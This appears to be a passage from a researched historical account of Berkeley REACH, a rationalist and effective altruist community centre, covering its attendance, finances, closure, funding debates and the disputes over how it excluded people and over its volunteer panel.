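Between 26 April and 30 August 2018, the sheet recorded 909 visits by about 300 people, or roughly three each. Spikes guessed that at most 80% of visits were logged, which would put the true total at at least about 1,140, but she warned that she was bad at estimates.

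The log averages about 50 visits a week. In late April Spikes had counted people herself for a week and also got 50, but she probably missed some because she was away at the weekend and on evenings without events. Her description of a normal week suggests that the sheet missed many visits, unless she was describing the better days. Even three events of ten people each, with three people working there every weekday, would make 45 visits a week, and most of her figures were well above those minimums.

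She also counted about 90 events on Facebook by September, which fits her estimate of three to six a week. That is a lot for a community whose earlier meetup plans had often failed for lack of a room. Some of these events might have been held elsewhere without REACH, so the count doesn't show how many it made possible. Spikes did write that Berkeley had no EA meetups before she started hers, although a core of about four people came to most of them.

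In July about 40 people answered a survey, and about 30 came to a meeting for supporters. They liked the location but found the rooms cluttered and crowded. REACH was supposed to be easier to find and understand than Berkeley's private gatherings, but many supporters found its social norms confusing and didn't know when events were happening, when they could drop in or whether they had to be quiet while others worked.

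REACH's organisers replaced bulky wicker chairs with folding ones that hung on the wall, and took most of a pile of swapped belongings to a charity shop. They set aside at least one day a week for structured work, with breaks for talking. On other weekdays people could work there from 11 to 5 with no rule about quiet. The organisers also made two of the four side rooms mainly workspaces, wrote a code of conduct and authorised "stewards" to host events. Anyone who wanted to come in outside the usual hours had to ask a steward.

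The survey also collected some warm testimonials. Before moving to Berkeley, one person had worried about finding people to socialise with. They wrote that REACH had solved the problem because "I just have to go there", and that they had made at least one friend they didn't think they would otherwise have met. These are the results Spikes had hoped for, but the survey asked people to describe a time when REACH "really made a difference", which invited success stories. The survey also could not reach anyone who had visited once, felt out of place and not returned.

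When a donor asked for evidence of wider effects, Spikes declined to make predictions. She thought that at least five people had become much more involved in the community than they would have been without REACH, and that some of them were applying for jobs in areas effective altruists prioritized. She did not know whether anyone had found a job through REACH, although according to a reply in the same discussion, at least one person had got a short-term contract.

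### A solvent year and an unclear ending

In 2019 REACH had a paid manager who was not its founder. Intellispect lists Nat Kozak as manager at 20 hours a week and Spikes as unpaid executive director at 10 hours a week. It gives Kozak's pay as $2,089,325, but this is evidently $20,893.25 with the decimal point missing, since REACH's total salary bill was $20,893. If Kozak worked those hours all year, the pay was about $20 an hour.

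REACH took in $119,034 that year and spent $98,779. Almost all the income is listed as contributions and grants, so it is impossible to tell how much came from patrons, institutions or overnight guests. Rent and other building costs took two thirds of the spending. A year and a half after its supporters had needed two days of frantic fundraising to save it, REACH ended the year with no debts and $28,667 in cash, enough to cover about five months of building costs.

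REACH never seems to have become a 501(c)(3) charity, the status its board applied for in August 2018. According to the charity directory entry *Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub Incorporat*, the tax authorities recognised REACH as exempt in November 2019, but donors could not deduct their gifts. Intellispect lists it as a 501(c)(4), the category for social welfare organisations.

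REACH stayed in the building after its lease was due to end on 31 August 2019. The next day a LessWrong member, hamnox (2019), in *Effective Altruist Group Debugging at REACH*, announced an evening at 3045 Shattuck Avenue on 4 September for people to help each other with everyday problems, from organising a schedule to working out what to do after quitting a job. hamnox asked established members to be welcoming to new ones. In *Rationality Meetup at REACH (Gratitudes)*, hamnox (2019) advertised a discussion of gratitude there on the evening of 5 September.

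The building costs suggest that REACH stayed longer than a few days. If rent was $6,000 a month or less, the eight months from January to August would have cost at most $48,000. The tax return shows $18,000 more than that, and utilities and repairs are unlikely to explain the whole difference. REACH therefore probably renewed the lease or made some other arrangement with the landlady, although the terms are unknown.

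The September events are the last confirmed activity in the building, and the accounts run to the end of December. Cause IQ, another directory of non-profit organisations, records tax returns for 2018 and 2019 only and labels REACH "partially liquidated", without a date. REACH lost its tax exemption on 15 May 2023. American authorities withdraw an exemption automatically after three years without a return. The date fits missing returns for 2020, 2021 and 2022, which suggests that nobody kept up the paperwork after 2019 but doesn't show when REACH closed.

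Nobody involved appears to have published a dated explanation of the closure. The pandemic is an obvious possible cause, since Bay Area authorities ordered people to stay at home in March 2020, but there is no direct evidence for this. REACH's finances showed no sign of an immediate crisis at the end of 2019. A dispute with the landlady, a lack of people willing to run the place or a drop in donations after December could each have led to the closure.

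Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, later opened much larger shared spaces in Berkeley under Habryka's leadership. In August 2021 it opened an office for people working on existential risk, EA and rationality. Members had keycards and could bring guests, whereas REACH had tried to be a place where a stranger could walk in. Lightcone spent about $70,000 a month on rent, more than REACH spent on its building in the whole of 2019, and about $35,000 a month on food and drink. It decided to close the office by the end of March 2023. Lightcone's later campus, Lighthaven on Telegraph Avenue, holds some events that anyone can attend. *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #67 (Tuesday 1/27)* (2026) offered newcomers a discussion of Yudkowsky's essays, with pizza. *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday*, a post on Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, invited anyone to a meetup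 at Lighthaven that June, with no payment, reservation or knowledge of the blog required.

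## Disputes over REACH: who should pay and who may exclude

After CEA refused Spikes a grant in April 2018, two of her supporters published separate arguments for funding REACH. The blogger Ben Hoffman thought the community had a duty to pay for it, while Arnold thought people should pay mainly because they would enjoy having it.

### Duty or pleasure

Hoffman (2018), in *Humans need places*, pointed out that religions have churches, academic disciplines usually have campuses and towns might have libraries. Rationalists and effective altruists had been making do with CFAR's office, and few had spare room at home because the area was so expensive, yet they kept encouraging people to join them. Hoffman argued that anyone who supports recruitment is morally obliged to give corresponding support to looking after the recruits. Spikes had risked her own money and time on REACH. Hoffman thought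 that covering its rent was not enough, and considered it underfunded until it paid her well enough to do more of this work.

Hoffman had heard that CEA turned REACH down for insufficient impact, and he objected to funders who want a story about impact before a project starts. An experiment's plan may need to change on the first day, he argued, so the organiser must either promise something she doesn't expect to do or stick to a bad plan because she promised it. He also thought such funders would neglect work whose benefits are hard to count and leave it to people who do it unpaid, usually women.

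A sceptical commenter replied that Hoffman had just written an impact story himself, and added that EA funders supported community building and had given money to BERI, whose results nobody could know in advance. Hoffman asked for three examples of grants meant to look after existing effective altruists rather than to recruit or mobilise them. The commenter gave none and said there were too few grants for the question to matter.

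The refusal only partly fits Hoffman's theory, because CEA did give Spikes money once she had months of attendance figures. Until then, CEA left her and her donors to pay the costs.

Arnold thought Hoffman's arguments were important, but he preferred to ask readers whether they would like a community centre for themselves. He could afford $15 for an occasional film or dinner, so he valued a good meetup at $10 or more. Suppose 20 people come every week and 15 of them can afford small luxuries. The meetup is then worth at least

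15 people × 4 meetups × $10 = $600 a month,

or $40 from each person who can pay.

Arnold meant this as a lower bound. The rent was $4,500 a month at the time, so covering it would have taken seven or eight such meetups a week. By June, REACH was hosting three to six events a week of all kinds. It could cover the rent only if people got much more from REACH than from a night at the cinema, or if income from desks and beds made up the difference. Arnold believed that many people did get more from REACH, because they found friends and opportunities there. He suggested that programmers who had relied on meetups when they were new and jobless could now pay something extra to help newcomers.

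He told readers who had tried meetups and got nothing from them not to donate out of guilt. He also cut his own pledge from $100 a month to $50 so that he could support other events too.

However, many of the people who most needed REACH had just arrived and had no job, so Arnold also made a case to grantmakers. His clearest example was the Boston meetup, which supplied enthusiasm and volunteers when Max Tegmark launched the Future of Life Institute, which then got Elon Musk involved with AI. One success is weak evidence about the average meetup, and Arnold didn't claim that the Boston meetup had needed a rented building. He did not put REACH at the top of the list for such grants, and he roughly agreed with CEA's refusal to fund it, since REACH had no track record then. But patrons had since pledged $2,500 a month, which he took as strong evidence that they valued the place. He suggested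 that grantmakers match what local people gave.

A supporter who commented on the June appeal thought local donors should provide 50 to 70% of the money and EA grants the rest. REACH ended the year close to this split, as pledges made up about 56% of the combined total from patrons and grants. Arnold's later note that his views had changed also applies to his case for funding.

### The price of an open door

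The most detailed objections to REACH came from a commenter on the June appeal whom Spikes addressed as Jan. Nobody in the discussion used his surname, but he mentioned that "we have a tea-house in Prague", so he was probably Jan Kulveit, a researcher whose projects include a European summer programme on rationality.

Jan agreed that people need places to meet, and that Berkeley's established members had little reason to befriend newcomers. But if the locked doors at CFAR's office were the problem, he suggested paying someone to let people in. He estimated that this would cost $750 a year for one hour a week, so four weekly meetups would cost $3,000 a year, about half of one month's rent at REACH. He suggested that travellers ask for couches in a Facebook group, and that group houses get some money for hosting them. He also proposed a café run as a social business, like Kocherga in Moscow.

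Arnold replied that REACH was valuable because it removed almost all the small inconveniences of holding an event or running into people. He thought Berkeley had two or three extra events a week because anyone with an idea could hold one without arranging for a doorkeeper. People also needed to be able to turn up at most times of day. To offer the same at CFAR, someone would have to be on the door twelve hours a day, seven days a week, which he estimated would cost about $40,000 a year at $10 an hour, and CFAR would still sometimes need the office for its own work.

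| Arrangement | Hours a week | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doorkeeper for four meetups (Jan) | 4 | $3,000 |
| Doorkeeper all day at $10 an hour (Arnold) | 84 | about $40,000 |
| Doorkeeper all day at Jan's rate | 84 | $63,000 |
| REACH's rent at $6,000 a month | Open most of the day, with beds | $72,000 |

At Jan's own rate of pay, all-day access to CFAR would have cost nearly as much as renting REACH. He and Arnold largely agreed about prices but disagreed about whether the other 80 hours a week were worth having.

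They could have checked some of this. Jan remembered waiting about a minute to get into CFAR's office, while Arnold said that staff often took a long time to hear the bell and come downstairs. Spikes's trouble with the gate and the elevator in February supports Arnold. One regular host at REACH gave Jan some support, saying that without REACH they would have used a room at the university or in a public library, and that they thought the meetup would survive, though neither place was as good. Nobody seems to have asked the other hosts, whose answers would have shown how many of the extra events depended on REACH.

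People also disagreed about what a community centre should do for its visitors. Jan found CFAR's office a better place to work, and suspected that visitors there felt a subtle pressure to get on with EA projects. He worried that people with few connections would settle for the easy company at REACH and never try to enter the more private circles, where they would gain more. This could have happened to some visitors, but the newcomers who wrote to Spikes before REACH existed had every reason to try, and most of them vanished.

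Jan also treated the shortage of money as evidence of how much the community wanted REACH. He argued that a community of hundreds could easily support it if it really wanted to, and if it didn't want to, he saw no reason for grantmakers to step in. But people can want a place and still hope that others will pay for it, especially when it is open to everyone. Pledges did pass $5,000 a month soon after the appeal. In *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, Spikes (writing as stardust, 2018) had also counted more than 100 people who had each given it between an afternoon and about 40 hours of work.

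Even some donors shared Jan's doubts about impact. One, who lived thousands of miles away, pledged $40 a month despite being unsure that REACH was a good EA cause. This donor would have preferred to wait and see, but REACH might have run out of money in the meantime.

### First impressions

Jan had already emailed Spikes about how REACH looked. People who came to Berkeley and searched for events were likely to find REACH first, and during his stay a few strangers had turned up at the door asking to see it. They would find an obviously underfunded place with a pile of donated clothes to swap. Jan feared they would conclude that rationalists placed little value on their own time and weren't serious when they talked about changing the world.

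One commenter thought that almost any centre like this would have to look poor for a while, because raising money is much easier after a visible success. The commenter also doubted that a clothes swap gave the impression Jan described, though both the commenter and Jan were relying on intuition.

Jan also disliked how Spikes dealt with criticism. In *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, Spikes had asked people to send harsh comments privately so that she could consider them before they appeared in public, and she had left out the concerns in Jan's email. She replied that her draft had responded more fully, but several people had advised her to cut that part as too personal. She wrote that harsh public criticism hurt her and that she avoided pain when she could, although she welcomed criticism that wasn't too aggressive. Jan answered that his concerns had been quite generic, and he took the cut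 as a bad sign.

She had spent her savings on the community centre, so her request that people be gentle was understandable. But she was also asking the public for money, and donors could have used a summary of the objections she already knew about.

Later that year, after Jan visited again, Spikes asked him what he thought, and he was much more positive. He thought the back rooms now looked like workspaces instead of a thrift store, the signs suggesting a donation no longer seemed designed to shame people, and Spikes seemed less stressed. He said he had always been in favour of people having spaces, but he didn't return to the question of cost.

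### The REACH Panel

Spikes was running a centre that was supposed to be open to everyone, so she could not exclude someone by quietly not inviting them, as the host of a private party can. She needed a way to decide who could not come in.

Berkeley REACH's *REACH Panel Nomination Form* (2018) invited nominations until 7 September for a panel to help resolve "interpersonal issues" around REACH and in the communities it served. The panel would also vet the stewards who hosted events. Supporters voted between 19 and 26 September. According to the *Berkeley REACH Supporters Update*, people could vote if they had given at least $50, volunteered for at least five hours or run at least three events.

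This gave the vote to people who had done something for REACH, which makes sense for running a building. But the Panel also served the wider community, and many of the people it might judge or protect had no say in choosing it. Someone who avoided REACH because of another visitor would probably not have qualified to vote.

One reader of the form objected that ten members was about three times too many. The reader thought a group that size would struggle to reach a common understanding, and that its decisions would depend mostly on how someone framed the question. Someone who had attended a meeting about the Panel explained that only three or four members would take each case, and that each side would probably pick a member it trusted. The organisers wanted about ten because the work was likely to burn people out.

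The Panel's members were volunteers. The EA Meta Fund's *November 2018* (2018) announced the $5,000 grant for the Panel and described handling such a wide range of complaints confidentially and professionally as "extremely difficult to do well". The fund's managers wanted the Panel to have money ready for a lawyer, an independent investigator or training, especially in urgent cases.

Spikes recognised that the Panel might do more harm than good if it only stirred up drama, but she thought the community had important conflicts that nobody was addressing. The Panel does not appear to have published the outcome of any case, possibly because it promised confidentiality, so it is impossible to tell whether it helped with these conflicts or only stirred up drama.

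### An exclusion without reasons

In June 2018, before REACH had a Panel to hear disputes, Spikes asked a close friend of Hoffman's to stay away until it had a proper process. That November, Hoffman explained in *Why I am no longer supporting REACH* that he had decided to stop donating as a result. Nobody had told him or his friend what the friend was accused of doing or what the evidence was. In September he had asked whether anyone was investigating, and a month later he was still waiting for an answer.

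Hoffman saw nothing wrong with excluding people from a private home without giving reasons, but he thought a community space needed standards its members could understand. Otherwise they couldn't tell when they were at risk of being excluded themselves. The secrecy also made it harder for him to protect other people. He wrote that seeing evidence of serious misconduct would have adequately compensated him for no longer being able to spend time with his friend at REACH.

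Spikes replied in the comments that the public accusation, together with further reports people had since made to her in confidence, seemed to warrant an investigation, but that she had no experience of running one. She called for nominations to a panel, then held a second round because some people felt she hadn't advertised the first widely enough. As soon as the Panel was formed, it had to take on a more pressing case, which was still open in November.

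She said she hadn't answered Hoffman because she was going through personal crises, the Panel had no rules yet for discussing unresolved cases, and she had misread an email and thought the friend had left town. She added that the friend had lost interest in coming unless she would tell accused people what was in the confidential reports. She refused to do that without the consent of the people who had made the reports. She regretted the delay, but pointed out that she had made a request and had never used the word "ban". A commenter from outside the United States called this a euphemism, and thought it very bad to keep someone out for months without starting a process.

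In a community where people know each other well, a few details can reveal who made a report. If organisers pass those details on, the next person with something to report may keep quiet. If they withhold them, someone wrongly accused has no specific claims to answer, and everyone else has to trust the organisers' judgement.

In this case, though, some of the secrecy protected nobody. Hoffman had already seen the public accusation, but he did not learn until November that the exclusion was based on it. Spikes could have told him this in June without revealing anything from the confidential reports. She could also have let the friend know who would review the case and roughly when, and sent an update when the process was delayed. None of this would have fully satisfied Hoffman, who wanted REACH to routinely explain bans to its members.

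He preferred how people had handled another case in Berkeley that autumn. Several published accounts of what they had seen and felt, others added what they knew, and readers could make up their own minds. In 2025 he added that the institutional response to those accounts had been "pretty bad", but he still thought people should tell their stories. Publishing accounts avoids a secret judgement by organisers, but it requires people who may have been harmed to describe their experiences in public, which the people who wrote to Spikes in confidence had chosen not to do.

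### CFAR's council

A dispute body had already considered the case Hoffman had in mind, and had failed badly. CFAR set up its Alumni Community Disputes Council in 2017 with three volunteers, one of whom also worked for CFAR. In January 2018 someone brought the council serious allegations about a person who attended CFAR events. In April the council recommended against a ban, and CFAR's leaders followed its advice. CFAR explained in 2019 that the council had left the allegations out of its report to protect privacy, so the leaders had accepted the recommendation without knowing what the allegations were.

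When the accounts became public in September 2018, the council emailed details of its investigation to a number of people and included the complainant's name, which it was supposed to protect. It had already withheld the allegations from the leaders who needed them. CFAR apologised, disbanded the council and provisionally banned the accused person. It also said the email made a narrow recommendation about access to CFAR's own spaces look like a verdict on the person and on every accusation.

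CFAR's leaders took much of the blame. They had not made sure the volunteers studied how to investigate such complaints, so the council had no policy on when to look for other people who might confirm a pattern. The leaders thought they should have been suspicious of the report anyway, because it repeated the accused person's story almost word for word.

REACH's supporters elected their Panel the same month CFAR disbanded its council. The Panel had more members than the council and soon had some money for professional help, but like the council, it depended on volunteers.

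In a 2019 discussion, a CFAR staff member said that REACH and its Panel solved part of the problem, but that it was nearly impossible to find investigators the whole community would trust. In the staff member's view, members had split into factions, or something more chaotic, and did not trust each other's judgement even about what behaviour was unacceptable. Investigators would find it even harder to keep the community's trust after ruling against someone who fought back by spreading doubt about them.

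The staff member imagined a society with an explicit list of members and a few basic rules, such as a ban on physical violence. All the members, or a randomly chosen jury, would vote anonymously on whether someone had broken a rule. Everyone would then keep anyone found to have broken one out of larger gatherings, but members who disagreed could say so openly while complying.

Another participant thought a trusted institution was possible but would probably need more than one full-time worker, including someone exceptionally good at designing institutions. REACH had struggled to pay even one part-time manager. A third preferred a vote because a manipulative person would find it harder to win over a whole community than a small committee. But voters would need to know what they were voting on, so a larger vote would mean showing the confidential reports to more people.
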